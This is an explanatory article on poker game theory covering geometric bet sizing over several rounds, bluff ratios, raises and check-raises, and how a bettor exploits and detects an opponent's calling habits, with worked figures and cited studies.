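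Raising the maximum bet doesn't help Ann when she has a hand of 0.75. She would bet only about 34 chips with it even if the maximum were 50. As the maximum rises, Ben calls her less often, and her best bet with this hand falls to 31 chips. With a hand of 0.9, she gains at first, because a maximum of 50 chips makes her bet less than she would like. But she never wants to bet much more than 100 chips with it, so once the maximum is well above the pot, she loses more from Ben calling less often than she gains from being able to bet more.

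## What changes when more betting can follow?

On the last round of Basic Endgame, Ann should bet as much as she can. Suppose the pot is 100, each player has 400 chips left, and she has a sure winner a quarter of the time. A single bet of 400 earns her an average of 45 chips a hand. If two rounds of betting remain, she can raise that average to 56.25 by betting 100 first and then, if Ben calls, the other 300.

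Ferguson and Ferguson solved Basic Endgame for any number of rounds. In each round, Ann may bet or check. If she checks, the betting ends and the better hand takes the pot. If she bets and Ben calls, they go on to the next round. Any cards dealt between rounds don't affect who wins, so Ann's betting hands are *polarised*, meaning that each is either a near-certain winner or a near-certain loser, and Ben's hand can beat only the losers.

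### The caller repeats himself

Ben's solution is to use the one-round rule in every round, calling a bet of *s* times the current pot with probability 1/(1 + *s*). Bets of 100 and then 300 are both pot-sized, so he calls the first bet half the time, and if Ann bets again, he again calls half the time.

Against this strategy, Ann's bluffs average zero whether she bluffs once or twice. If she bluffs once and then checks, she wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 half the time. If she bluffs twice, she wins 100 half the time, wins 200 a quarter of the time (the pot and Ben's first call), and loses 400 a quarter of the time.

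A winning hand earns Ann the same as a double bluff unless Ben calls both bets. If he does, she wins 500 chips with the winning hand and loses 400 with the bluff, a difference of 900, the size of the final pot. The double bluff averages zero and Ben calls both bets a quarter of the time, so the winning hand averages 900 × 1/4 = 225 chips. Ann has a winning hand a quarter of the time, which gives the 56.25. With a single bet of 400, Ben calls only one time in five, so a winning hand averages 900 × 1/5 = 180 chips.

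Both plans put the same 400 chips at stake. Splitting them helps Ann because Ben is more likely to end up paying all 400.

### How to split the stake

The best split is therefore the one that makes Ben most likely to call to the end. Let *g* be the factor by which a called bet multiplies the pot, so *g* = 1 + 2*s*. Ben's calling rate 1/(1 + *s*) is then 2/(1 + *g*), and the chance that he calls two bets in a row is

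4 ÷ [(1 + *g*₁)(1 + *g*₂)] = 4 ÷ (1 + *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₁*g*₂)

The total stake fixes the product *g*₁*g*₂. Here the pot grows from 100 to 900, so the product is 9 however Ann divides her chips. Her split affects only the sum *g*₁ + *g*₂, which she wants to be as small as possible. Two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so both factors should be 3, which means two pot-sized bets.

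| First bet | Second bet | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 45.0 |
| 50 | 350 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 300 | 56.3 |
| 200 | 200 | 53.6 |
| 300 | 100 | 49.2 |

Two equal bets of 200 are not the best split, because the first is twice the pot and the second is only two fifths of the pot by then. But Ann loses little by getting the split slightly wrong.

With more than two rounds, the same argument applies to each pair of neighbouring rounds. If the pot grew faster in one than in the next, Ann could gain by moving some chips between them. The pot should therefore grow by the same factor every time. If Ann has *S* times the pot to bet over *n* rounds, each bet should be this fraction of the pot at that moment:

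*s* = [(1 + 2*S*)^(1/*n*) − 1] ÷ 2

Poker players call this *geometric* sizing. With three rounds to come and 350 chips behind a pot of 100, Ann should bet 50, 100 and 200, which is half the pot each time. With 1,300 chips behind, she should bet 100, 300 and 900. She doesn't need to know her chance of having a winner to choose her bets, because the formula doesn't include it.

More rounds always help her, though by less and less. These are the results for 400 chips behind a pot of 100:

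| Rounds | Each bet as a share of the pot | Chance that Ben calls to the end | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 20.0% | 45.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 25.0% | 56.3 |
| 3 | 54% | 27.4% | 61.6 |
| 4 | 37% | 28.7% | 64.6 |
| No limit | – | 33.3% | 75.0 |

For the last row, Ferguson and Ferguson let Ann bet continuously in tiny amounts. In that version, Ann always stops before her chips run out when she is bluffing, so if she bets all 400, she has the winning hand.

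The rules may prevent the ideal split. In a fixed-limit game Ann should bet the limit in every round, and in a pot-limit game she should bet the pot, as long as her stack allows it, because a larger bet in either round raises her average. *PokerSkill* has its language model use geometric sizing by default for strong hands it plans to bet over several rounds, as long as each bet is at most one and a half times the pot.

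### The bettor gives up some bluffs each time

The easiest way to find Ann's strategy is to start from the last round. Suppose she plays 48 hands, 12 winners and 36 losers, each with 100 chips in the pot. In the last round she needs one bluff for every two value bets, as in a game with a single pot-sized bet, so she should bet there with all 12 winners and six of the losers.

If Ben calls Ann's first-round bet of 100 chips and she then checks, he wins 200, the pot plus her bet. If she bets again, he is indifferent between calling and folding, so he may as well fold and lose the 100 he has paid. For his first call, then, all 18 hands with which she would bet twice count as winners for her, including the six bluffs. She can add one more bluff for every two of these 18 hands, so she adds nine.

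In the first round she therefore bets with 27 of the 48 hands, the 12 winners and 15 (5/12) of the 36 losers. After a call she continues with six (2/5) of the 15 bluffs and gives up the other nine. If Ben folded to every first bet, she would win 27 pots in 48 hands, which is again 56.25 chips a hand.

More than half of her first bets are bluffs. In a one-round game, Ben could profit by calling every time. Here a call costs him 100 chips, and two times in three Ann then bets 300 more before the showdown. The threat of that larger bet lets Ann make 15 bluffs instead of the six that a single pot-sized bet would support.

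The threat works only if she carries it out at the right rate. If she gave up all 15 bluffs after a call, Ben could call every first bet and fold to every second one, and she would average 18.75 chips. If she never gave up, he could call everything and hold her average to zero. In both cases she would do better by checking every hand, which earns 25 chips.

With three pot-sized bets the first round contains even more bluffs. These are the numbers for 96 hands, 24 of them winners, if Ben keeps calling:

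| Round | Bet | Value bets | Bluffs | Bluff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 24 | 57 | 70% |
| 2 | 300 | 24 | 30 | 56% |
| 3 | 900 | 24 | 12 | 33% |

Ann averages 84 chips from a pot of 100, although her cards alone would win her only 25. If she had winning hands half as often, she would start with half as many bluffs, but she would keep betting with the same fraction of them in each later round. Ferguson and Ferguson therefore conclude that her main decision comes in the first round, since her chance of having a winning hand affects nothing after that.

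When more bets can follow, Ann also needs fewer winning hands to make Ben fold every time. Against one pot-sized bet, he should always fold if she has a winner at least two thirds of the time. With two pot-sized bets to come, the threshold is 4/9, and with three it is 8/27. If Ann has a winner half the time, she averages 75 chips with one pot-sized bet, but she wins the whole pot if a second can follow.

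These results assume that Ann's winning hands stay ahead. In real poker, a card dealt between rounds can turn a winner into a loser. Ferguson and Ferguson studied this risk for a single bet. If Ann's good hands win 80 per cent of the time and her bad hands never do, she should make one bluff for every five pot-sized value bets, instead of one for every two. If her good hands win two thirds of the time or less, Ben should call every bet and she should not bluff. They did not combine this risk with several rounds of betting, so their figures for two and three rounds best suit hands where the remaining cards hardly matter.

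### When the opponent can raise

More betting can also follow within a round if the opponent raises. Ferguson and colleagues added one raise to von Neumann's game. In their version, Ann may check or bet. If she bets, Ben may fold, call or raise, and if he raises, Ann may call or fold.

With 100 chips in the pot and pot-limit betting, Ann bets 100. To raise, Ben first matches her 100, which brings the pot to 300, and then adds another 300. The equilibrium strategies are these:

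| Ann's hand | What she does |
|---|---|
| Below 2/21 (0.095) | Bets as a bluff, and folds to a raise |
| 2/21 to 17/21 (0.810) | Checks |
| 17/21 to 19/21 (0.905) | Bets for value, but folds to a raise |
| Above 19/21 | Bets for value, and calls a raise |

| Ben's hand | What he does after a bet |
|---|---|
| Below 23/42 (0.548) | Folds |
| 23/42 to 12/21 (0.571) | Raises as a bluff |
| 12/21 to 20/21 (0.952) | Calls |
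| Above 20/21 | Raises for value |

A third of Ann's bets are bluffs, and so are a third of Ben's raises, for the same reason. Ann must pay 300 chips to call a raise and wins 600 if Ben is bluffing, so she breaks even if he is bluffing one time in three.

When Ben raises as a bluff, he risks 400 chips to win the 200 already in the pot, so Ann must fold two times in three for him to break even. She folds exactly that often, because a third of her bets are bluffs, a third are value bets with hands that she folds to a raise, and a third are value bets with hands that she calls with. Half of the hands she bets for value are therefore too weak to call a raise, even though they beat at least 80 per cent of the hands Ben could have been dealt.

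The threat of a raise makes Ann bet 29 per cent of her hands instead of 33 per cent, with fewer bluffs and fewer value bets.

A pot-sized raise is Ben's best for much the same reason that a pot-sized bet is Ann's best in von Neumann's game. Let *t* be the size of the raise divided by the pot after he has matched her bet. Ann's gain depends on *t* only through *t* + 1/*t* and is lowest when *t* = 1. Raising half that pot therefore leaves her with the same gain as raising twice that pot.

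### Why bluff raises use better hands

Ann can check, so she bluffs with her worst hands. Ben is facing a bet, so he is in the same position as the bettor in Borel's game. He gives up no more by raising with 0.56 than with 0.01, because he would earn nothing by folding either hand.

Against perfect play, Ben could use any of the hands below 12/21 for his bluff raises, provided he raised with the right number of them. The better of these hands help when Ann makes a mistake. Suppose she calls raises with her bluffs as well as with her best hands. If Ben raises with 0.56, he wins 500 chips when she calls with a bluff, wins 200 when she folds a value bet, and loses 400 when she calls with one. The three cases are equally likely, so he averages a profit of 100. With the worst possible hand, he would also lose to her bluffs and average a loss of 200.

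Matt Hawrilenko, a former professional who lectured at MIT in 2015, also recommends bluff-raising with the best of the hands a player would otherwise fold, which can be strong. In his example from a World Series tournament, a strong opponent bet one and a half times the pot when two of the five shared cards were kings. The equilibrium calling rate for that bet is 40 per cent, and Hawrilenko could have held so many strong hands that he judged a pair of aces a clear fold. He also considered king-ten a fold, though it made three kings. By his rule, hands like these would be the first candidates for a bluff raise.

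### Why revealing bet sizes fail

If Ann uses Newman's bet sizes, Ben can work out her best possible hand from her bet and safely raise with anything better. If she bets 50 chips, for example, her best possible hand is 0.810, and 19 per cent of Ben's hands beat it.

Suppose Ben raises by the size of the pot with all of those hands. He adds half as many bluff raises, using hands he would have folded, and otherwise plays as Newman prescribed. If Ann bets 50 with the 0.810 hand, calling a raise earns her no more than folding. Ben folds 33 per cent of the time, and she wins the pot of 100 chips. He calls with a worse hand 38 per cent of the time, and she wins 150. He raises the remaining 29 per cent of the time, and she loses her bet of 50. Betting therefore earns her 76 chips on average, while checking would earn her 81.

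Raises reduce the value of Ann's larger bets less because she makes them with stronger hands, which Ben can beat less often. If Ben raises in the same way, betting 100 with a hand of 0.893 still gains her 11 chips over checking, compared with 21 without raises.

Ann could protect her small bets by sometimes making them with her very best hands, but she would then give up part of what she gained by varying the size. Hawrilenko avoids the problem by basing the size on the shared cards, which both players can see, and not on the type of hand he holds. He thinks varying the size with the type of hand could gain little and lose a lot. Newman's figures support the view that the gain is small, since even without raises, being free to choose any size is worth only 1.6 chips a hand more than always betting the pot.

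### Checking in order to raise

Ann can also check a strong hand, hoping that Ben will bet so that she can raise. Players call this *check-raising* or, less politely, sandbagging. Ferguson and colleagues solved a pot-limit game in which either player may make the first bet and the other may raise it once. From her worst hands to her best, Ann plays as follows:

| Share of Ann's hands | What she does |
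|---|---|
| Worst 5.3% | Bets as a bluff, and folds to a raise |
| Next 46% | Checks, and folds to a bet |
| Next 2% | Checks, and raises a bet as a bluff |
| Next 32% | Checks, and calls a bet |
| Next 5.3% | Bets for value, but folds to a raise |
| Next 5.3% | Bets for value, and calls a raise |
| Best 4% | Checks, and raises a bet for value |

After Ann checks, Ben bets 40 per cent of his hands, and a third of those bets are bluffs. A third of Ann's check-raises are also bluffs, and she again bluffs with the best hands she would otherwise fold. When she raises, Ben folds two thirds of the hands he bet.

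Ann would earn just as much by betting her very best hands as by checking them, provided Ben kept to his strategy. Checking them makes it dangerous for Ben to treat her check as a sign of weakness. But allowing raises hardly changes the result of the game. Ann averages 46.0 chips from a pot of 100 when both players may raise, and 45.8 when neither may.

Smaller bets change the strategies much more. Ferguson and colleagues also solved the game with every bet and raise fixed at a sixth of the original pot, a common situation late in a fixed-limit hand. Ann then bets about 40 per cent of her hands at the start, compared with 16 per cent in the pot-limit game. Ben folds to 14 per cent of these bets instead of half, and raises for value with a quarter of his hands instead of 7 per cent.

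Checking a very strong hand can make sense even when raising isn't allowed. *When to Hold ’Em* (Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela, 2021) gives the two players different fixed bet sizes and lets Ben bet after Ann checks. If Ben's bet is larger, Ann should check her best hands and call if he bets, unless the two sizes are very far apart. If Ann's bet is larger, she should bet those hands herself. She is almost sure to win with them, so she wants the larger bet to go into the pot.

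The number of possible hands also matters. Miao (2014), in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*, added raises and check-raises to Kuhn's three-card game and found that the game's value did not change. The first player can check-raise with the top card at any frequency, including never or always, without earning anything extra. In the equilibrium Miao describes, only the top card calls a raise, and a player who raises for value already holds that card, so the opponent never calls. In the game with random numbers, a player can raise with a very good hand and get a call from one that is slightly worse.

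### Raises without end

Real poker often allows a raise to be raised again. Cutler analysed this in 1975, in a version of von Neumann's game where every bet and raise is the size of the pot and there is no limit on the number of raises. A pot of 100 grows to 300 after a called bet, 900 after a called raise and 2,700 after a called re-raise. Each new raise therefore leaves the other player with the same choice as the last one did, but in a pot three times as large and against a narrower set of hands.

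According to Ferguson and colleagues, Cutler solved two forms of this game. In the first, Ann has to start with a bet, and Cutler solved it by recursion, working out each stage from its relation to the next. In the second, Ann may start with a check, but if Ben then bets, she may not raise. Cutler left out check-raises because the problem that includes them "appears to be quite difficult". Ferguson and colleagues made that problem manageable by allowing only one raise, but they still had to solve 12 indifference equations for 12 thresholds.

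## How does a bettor exploit a caller with known habits?

Suppose that in the one-round Basic Endgame the pot is 100 chips, Ann can bet the size of the pot, and she has a winning hand a quarter of the time. Her equilibrium strategy averages 37.5 chips whether Ben calls every bet or none. If she knows how often he calls, and he never changes, she can earn more by departing from that strategy, though she gives up its guarantee.

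### Too many calls or too few

If Ben calls a pot-sized bet with probability *c*, a winning hand earns Ann an average of 100 + 100*c* chips and a bluff earns an average of 100 − 200*c*. Bluffing makes money if *c* is below one half, the equilibrium calling rate, so Ann should then bluff with every losing hand. If *c* is above one half, bluffing loses money and she should never do it.

| Ben calls | Ann never bluffs | Ann bluffs with one loser in six (equilibrium) | Ann bluffs with every loser |
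|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 37.5 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 32.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 42.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 37.5 | −25.0 |

If Ben calls 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the time, he is 20 points from the correct rate, but Ann gains 25 chips a hand by exploiting the first error and only 5 by exploiting the second. The gains differ because most of her hands are losers. In 24 hands she has six winners and 18 losers, and at equilibrium she bluffs with three of the losers. If Ben calls 70 per cent of the time, she can only stop making those three bluffs, which lose an average of 40 chips each. If he calls 30 per cent of the time, she can also bluff with the other 15 losers, which earn an average of 40 chips each.

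If Ann had a winner half the time, she would bluff with half of her losers at equilibrium, and folding too often would cost Ben the same as calling too often. In Billingham's three-card game, the bettor should bluff with a third of his queens, so he can add twice as many bluffs against a caller who folds too often as he can remove against one who calls too often. By Billingham's formula, each percentage point of excess folding with kings costs the caller twice as much as each point of excess calling.

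The switch from no bluffs to all bluffs is abrupt. If Ben calls 49 per cent of the time, bluffing with every losing hand raises Ann's average by only 1.25 chips, to 38.75. If he then starts calling every bet, her average falls to −25 chips.

In *Game Theory for Humans*, Hawrilenko recommends smaller adjustments, which he calls exploiting "at the margins". Against an opponent who folds too much, a player adds the next few bluffs and drops her weakest value bets. In Basic Endgame, a smaller adjustment reduces the gain and the risk in the same proportion, so it doesn't improve the odds. Each extra bluff against a 30 per cent caller earns 40 chips while he keeps the habit and loses 100 if he starts to call every time. If Ann bluffs with one losing hand in three, she averages 42.5 chips while he keeps the habit and 25 if he calls every time.

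### When the caller can hold a better hand

In von Neumann's game, where each player's hand is a random number, Ann also has to adjust her value bets. Warmbrand derived her best response to a caller who uses the wrong threshold. She bets for value with hands above the halfway point between his threshold and 1, and she bluffs with any hand that would earn less by checking. For a pot-sized bet, the results are these:

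| Ben calls with | Ann value bets | Ann bluffs with | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 30% | Best 15% | Worst 40% | 60.3 |
| Best 44.4% (equilibrium) | Best 22.2% | Worst 11.1% | 55.6 |
| Best 70% | Best 35% | Nothing | 62.3 |
| Every hand | Best 50% | Nothing | 75.0 |

Warmbrand concludes that Ann's gain depends only on how far Ben is from equilibrium, not on whether he calls too much or too little. This holds only up to a calling rate of 50 per cent, where Ann has no bluffs left to give up. If it held for a 70 per cent caller, she would average about 70 chips instead of 62. Warmbrand's advice to bet less often against loose callers has the same limit. Ann bets a quarter of her hands against a 50 per cent caller, which is fewer than at equilibrium, but she bets half of them against someone who calls every bet.

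Researchers have measured such gains in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with fixed bet sizes. The program in *AlphaExploitem* uses earlier hands to find its opponent's weaknesses. Against a set of weak programs that never adapted, it won about one big blind (the larger of hold'em's two forced bets) per hand. A version that had trained only against itself and had no record of earlier hands won about half as much. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the equilibrium strategy and a running estimate of its opponent's style. The model averaged 1.14 per game against six fixed styles, compared with 0.91 for a program that approximates the equilibrium. Each average comes from only 360 games, so luck could easily explain the difference.

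### Raising the bet against a predictable caller

Ann can exploit Ben far more profitably when she can choose the size of her bet. Suppose that in Basic Endgame she can bet up to 300 chips, and Ben calls 70 per cent of the time whatever she bets. If she bets 300 with her winners and never bluffs, she wins an average of 310 chips with each winner, or 77.5 chips a hand overall. At equilibrium she would average 43.75 chips a hand with bets of that size.

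Ben's habit cost him 5 chips a hand when Ann bet 100, and it costs him almost 34 now that she bets 300. The correct calling rate has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, so he calls 45 percentage points too often instead of 20. Each extra point also costs him three times as much, because he loses 300 chips instead of 100 when he calls and Ann has the winning hand.

When Ann has a winning hand, an opponent who calls at the equilibrium rate adds less than 100 chips on average to the pot she was already winning, however much she bets. If he instead calls 70 per cent of the time whatever the bet size, each extra 100 chips she bets adds 70 to her average winnings, until one player runs out of chips.

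Ann can try the larger bet without being sure that Ben will keep his habit. Suppose she has only seen him call bets of 100, and a winning hand earns an extra 70 chips on average at that size. A bet of 300 earns more if he calls it at least 23.4 per cent of the time. That is slightly below the equilibrium rate of 25 per cent, so the larger bet does worse only if Ben calls it less often than he should. In that case Ann could start bluffing at that size.

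Larger bets also work when Ben might have the better hand. In von Neumann's game, suppose he calls with the best 70 per cent of his hands, whatever the size of the bet. Ann should then bet the maximum with every hand above 0.65. With a hand of 0.8, she would bet less than half the pot at equilibrium, but here a bet of 300 earns her 90 chips more than a check because Ben calls with so many worse hands. Overall she averages 86.8 chips a hand, compared with 57.0 at equilibrium with the same maximum.

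Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, give an extreme example from two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which the opponent calls every bet regardless of its cards. The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are out and then bet the whole stack with any hand that is more likely than not to be ahead. The bettor has such a hand half the time and wins three quarters of those bets, so she gains an average of a quarter of a stack per hand, or about 50 big blinds with stacks of 200. By comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand.

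Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that chooses the bet with the best immediate prospects against a known strategy. Against the constant caller, it used only the largest bet available. It won about 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet in any round, and 49 when it had to wait until at least four of the five shared cards were out. It won less without the restriction because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead, and later cards sometimes beat it.

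### A rule for any calling habit

Most callers react to size at least a little. Let *c*(*s*) be the probability that Ben calls a bet of *s* times the pot. In Basic Endgame, Ann's average results as fractions of the pot are then

winning hand = 1 + *s* × *c*(*s*)

bluff = 1 − *c*(*s*) − *s* × *c*(*s*)

With a winner, she should choose the size with the largest *s* × *c*(*s*), which is the average number of chips Ben puts in. A bet 10 per cent larger is therefore better if it reduces his calls by less than about 9 per cent. With a loser, she should choose the size that makes the second expression largest, but if even that size gives a negative result, she should check instead of betting.

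These two aims conflict because the average amount Ben pays adds to the profit from a winner and reduces the profit from a bluff, so a bet size that is very good for winners is usually bad for bluffs. A set of calling hands is *inelastic* if it hardly changes with the size of the bet. The Poker Bank's *Elastic and Inelastic Ranges* advises betting big against such a set when the bettor wants a call and small when the bettor wants a fold.

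### Three callers

The rule gives very different plans for different callers. Suppose Ann may bet anything from 25 to 300 chips into the pot of 100, and consider three versions of Ben:

- He ignores the size and calls 70 per cent of all bets.
- He calls at the equilibrium rate for each size, 1/(1 + *s*).
- He is frightened by large bets, and his calling rate halves each time the bet grows by 100 chips. He calls half of all bets of 100, a quarter of bets of 200 and an eighth of bets of 300.

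The table shows how many extra chips a winner earns when Ann bets it instead of checking, and how many chips a bluff earns.

| Bet | Ignores size: winner | Ignores size: bluff | Equilibrium: winner | Equilibrium: bluff | Frightened: winner | Frightened: bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 0 | 21.0 | −5.1 |
| 50 | 35.0 | −5.0 | 33.3 | 0 | 35.4 | −6.1 |
| 100 | 70.0 | −40.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
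| 200 | 140.0 | −110.0 | 66.7 | 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 210.0 | −180.0 | 75.0 | 0 | 37.5 | 50.0 |

Against the caller who ignores size, Ann should bet 300 with her winners and 25 with her losers. He calls 70 per cent of the time, which is far too often against most bets, but he should call a bet of 25 chips 80 per cent of the time. Any bluff smaller than 43 chips makes money against him. By using both sizes, Ann averages 86.9 chips a hand.

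Against the equilibrium caller, a bluff of any size breaks even on average. Ann should bet 300 with her winners, and she then averages 43.75 chips however often she bluffs.

She should make moderate value bets and large bluffs against the frightened caller. Her best value bet is 144 chips, which he calls 37 per cent of the time, but anything from 100 to 200 earns nearly as much. Her best bluff is 300 chips, and he folds to it seven times out of eight. She averages 75.8 chips a hand, and about half of that comes from hands that would have won nothing without a bet.

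### What the sizes give away

If Ann bets 300 only with winners and 25 only with losers, Ben can fold to every bet of 300 and call every bet of 25 once he notices the pattern. The next table shows how much Ann earns with several plans before and after Ben finds his best reply.

| Ben's habit | Ann's plan | While the habit lasts | After Ben's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores size | 300 with winners, 25 with losers | 86.9 | 6.3 |
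| Ignores size | 300 with winners, checks losers | 77.5 | 25.0 |
| Equilibrium | 300 with winners and a quarter of losers | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Frightened | 144 with winners, 300 with losers | 75.8 | −200.0 |
| Frightened | 300 with every hand | 71.9 | −125.0 |

The plan against the frightened caller is the most dangerous, because Ann makes her largest bets with her worst hands, and she has three losers for every winner. If she bets 300 with every hand, she gives up only 4 chips a hand while his habit lasts, and he can no longer infer her hand from the size of her bet. But three quarters of her bets are still bluffs, well above the correct share of 43 per cent for that size, so he can profit by calling every time.

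Ann can't hide her winners from the caller who ignores size without losing everything she gains from his habit. To protect her bets of 300, she would need three bluffs of that size for every four value bets. These bluffs lose an average of 180 chips each against him, which brings her back to 43.75 chips a hand. The many bet sizes in the equilibrium Spears describes are safe only because the bettor bluffs often enough at each one.

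Ben's habit also affects how soon he can discover the pattern. If he calls 70 per cent of Ann's bets, he sees her cards seven times in ten. The frightened caller sees only one in eight of her large bluffs, though he may become suspicious if she bets every hand.

Miller says in *Bet Sizing Tells* that live no-limit games are full of players who reveal the strength of their hands by how much they bet. He bases this on his experience at the table, not on a count of hands.

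Frey, Williams and Albino (2016), in *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty*, studied a related leak in 1.75 million hands of online two-player no-limit hold'em. They sorted wagers into none, small and large, and compared profitable players with the worst half of the unprofitable ones. The two groups were equally predictable to someone who knew both a player's hand strength and the opponent's wagers. But the opponent's wagers alone predicted the losing players' actions better than the winning players' actions. Predicting the winning players equally well required knowing more about their cards. The result suggests that weaker players react to bets in more visible ways, which would help Ann learn a calling habit. It doesn't show that weaker players' own bet sizes reveal their cards.

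### How the caller removes the weakness

Ben can protect himself without working out which hands Ann bets at each size. If he calls every size at its equilibrium rate, betting 300 with winners and 25 with losers earns her 43.75 chips instead of 86.9, and betting 144 with winners and 300 with losers earns her 39.8 instead of 75.8.

To do this at the table, Hawrilenko lists the hands he could hold that beat a bluff, ranks them, and calls with the best ones until he reaches the required share. The size of the bet determines how good a hand he needs to call.

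Ben could win more by using the information in Ann's bet sizes, but he would become predictable himself. If he folds to every bet of 300 and calls every bet of 25, Ann can swap the two sizes, betting 300 with her losing hands and 25 with her winning hands. She then wins the 100-chip pot with each losing hand and 125 chips with each winning hand. She averages 106.25 chips a hand, which is more than the whole pot.

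When Ann bets less than the maximum, Ben can safely call at any rate within Cutler's limits. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, proves that these limits are exact in a game where the bettor has a winning hand half the time. If Ann bets 100 when the maximum is 200, the limits are 50 and 66.7 per cent.

Ganzfried then considers which rate within the limits is best. The argument for 50 per cent is that a player who bets 100 probably thinks 100 is the right size, so Ben should respond as if it were the only size allowed. The argument for 66.7 per cent depends on the assumption that the player knows 200 is the right size for both winners and bluffs but doesn't realise she should sometimes check. Ganzfried finds this assumption less plausible.

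His own proposal is to assume that Ann plays as well as she can, apart from the one mistake Ben has seen. This gives a calling rate of 5/9, or 55.6 per cent. The reason becomes clear from what a bet of 100 costs Ann, compared with the best play for each hand:

| Ben calls a bet of 100 | Cost to Ann with a winner | Cost to Ann with a loser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7 | 0 |
| 55.6% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
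| 66.7% | 0 | 33.3 |

At 5/9, betting the wrong size costs Ann the same with a winning or losing hand, so she can't lose less by making the mistake with only one of them. Four older methods of choosing between equilibria, which also account for small mistakes, allow any rate from 50 to 66.7 per cent. Ganzfried recommends a rule of this kind only when Ben knows nothing else about Ann; if he has a record of her earlier hands, he should use it.

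## What happens when both players learn over many hands?

So far Ann has known how often Ben calls. In a real match she has to estimate it from his play while he studies hers, and either of them may change how they play before the other has seen enough hands to be sure.

### How many bets does it take to see a habit?

In Basic Endgame, with 100 chips in the pot, pot-sized bets and a winning hand for Ann a quarter of the time, Ben should call half of her bets. Suppose he calls 65 per cent. Ann wants a test that wrongly accuses a 50 per cent caller only 5 per cent of the time and catches a 65 per cent caller 80 per cent of the time. By the usual approximation, the number of bets she must see is

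*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)]² = [(0.98 + 0.40) ÷ 0.15]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations for the 5 and 80 per cent. At equilibrium Ann bets nine hands in 24, so 85 bets take about 227 hands. This table gives the same calculation for other habits. The last two columns show how many chips a hand she can gain over equilibrium once she knows the habit.

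| Distance from a 50% calling rate | Bets needed | Hands needed | Gain if he calls too often | Gain if he folds too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 783 | 2,088 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 10 points | 194 | 517 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 15 points | 85 | 227 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 20 points | 47 | 125 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 30 points | 20 | 53 | 7.5 | 37.5 |

If a player's habit is half as strong, an opponent takes about four times as long to detect it and earns half as much by exploiting it. Calling too often takes as long to detect as folding too often.

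She can act sooner by using a less strict test. If she only checks whether Ben has called more than half of her first 21 bets, she will judge a 65 per cent caller correctly 92 per cent of the time. If he calls half the time, a wrong guess loses her nothing, because her bluffs break even. But if he calls 65 per cent of the time and she decides he folds too often, she will bluff with every losing hand and average 18.75 chips instead of 37.5.

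All this assumes that Ben's habit doesn't change. Suppose he calls 65 per cent of 85 bets and then switches to 35 per cent. If Ann goes by his average over the whole match, she needs another 85 bets before it drops to 50 per cent. She has stopped bluffing by the time he switches, so she bets only a quarter of her hands, and those 85 bets take 340 hands. If she counts only his last 20 decisions, she will notice the change sooner, but she will also see many apparent changes that are only luck.

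Short matches provide even less evidence. In a 50-hand match of Kuhn's three-card game with alternating seats, Ann acts first 25 times. Even if she bets every jack and every king, Ben will face a bet with a queen only about eight times. It takes about 16 such decisions to distinguish a player who calls with two thirds of his queens from an equilibrium player, who calls with one third, so Ann can detect only extreme habits before the match ends. For example, an equilibrium player would call with three queens in a row just once in 27 attempts, so a player who does it is probably calling too often.

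### What the folded hands hide

Ann can count Ben's folds, but she doesn't see which hands he folded. Suppose that half of his hands are good and half are poor. Over 200 hands, she bets the pot and, whenever he calls, bets the pot again. Here are two versions of Ben:

| | First Ben | Second Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the first bet with | 90 good, 10 poor | 50 good, 50 poor |
| Then folds to the second bet with | 40 good, 10 poor | 50 poor |
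| Calls both bets with | 50 good | 50 good |

In both cases Ann sees 100 calls of the first bet, 50 calls of the second, and 50 good hands at the showdown, but she should play differently in each. Suppose she has a middling hand that beats Ben's poor hands and loses to his good ones, and that Ben never bets. Checking it down earns her 50 chips on average. Betting once and then checking earns 15 against the first Ben, who rarely calls with a poor hand, and 75 against the second.

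Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, calls such opponents "public twins" and proves that more hands of the same kind don't help. When some actions lead to a showdown more often than others, a player who estimates behaviour only from the hands that reach a showdown gets closer to a wrong estimate as she plays more hands. Her margin of error also shrinks, so she becomes more certain of that estimate.

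Guo's remedy is to play some hands differently to see more cards. If Ann bets once and then checks, all 100 of Ben's first-round calls reach a showdown. She also knows that he was dealt about 100 good hands. If he called with 90 of them, he must have folded about ten, even though she never sees those cards.

Such probes may be worse plays than her usual ones, so Guo allows only those that keep her worst-case result above a chosen floor. If a permitted strategy can reach the decision she wants to study twice as often, she needs roughly half as many hands. Lowering the floor lets her learn more, and the first chips of extra risk add at least as much information as later ones. In a simulation of a million hands against a player who folded too often on the last round, these probes raised the gain a program could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692. The opponent kept the same strategy throughout, which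 a human is unlikely to do.

### Programs that model a fixed opponent

A program can also treat each fold as partial evidence about several possible cards. An older way of doing this draws a few candidate strategies at random and weights them by how well they fit the observations. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that this method can fail to learn the opponent's true strategy, however long the match. In one rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays each option a third of the time, and the average of three candidate strategies is exactly that. But after enough rounds, the method puts all its weight on the single candidate that fits best, which plays rock only a fifth of the time.

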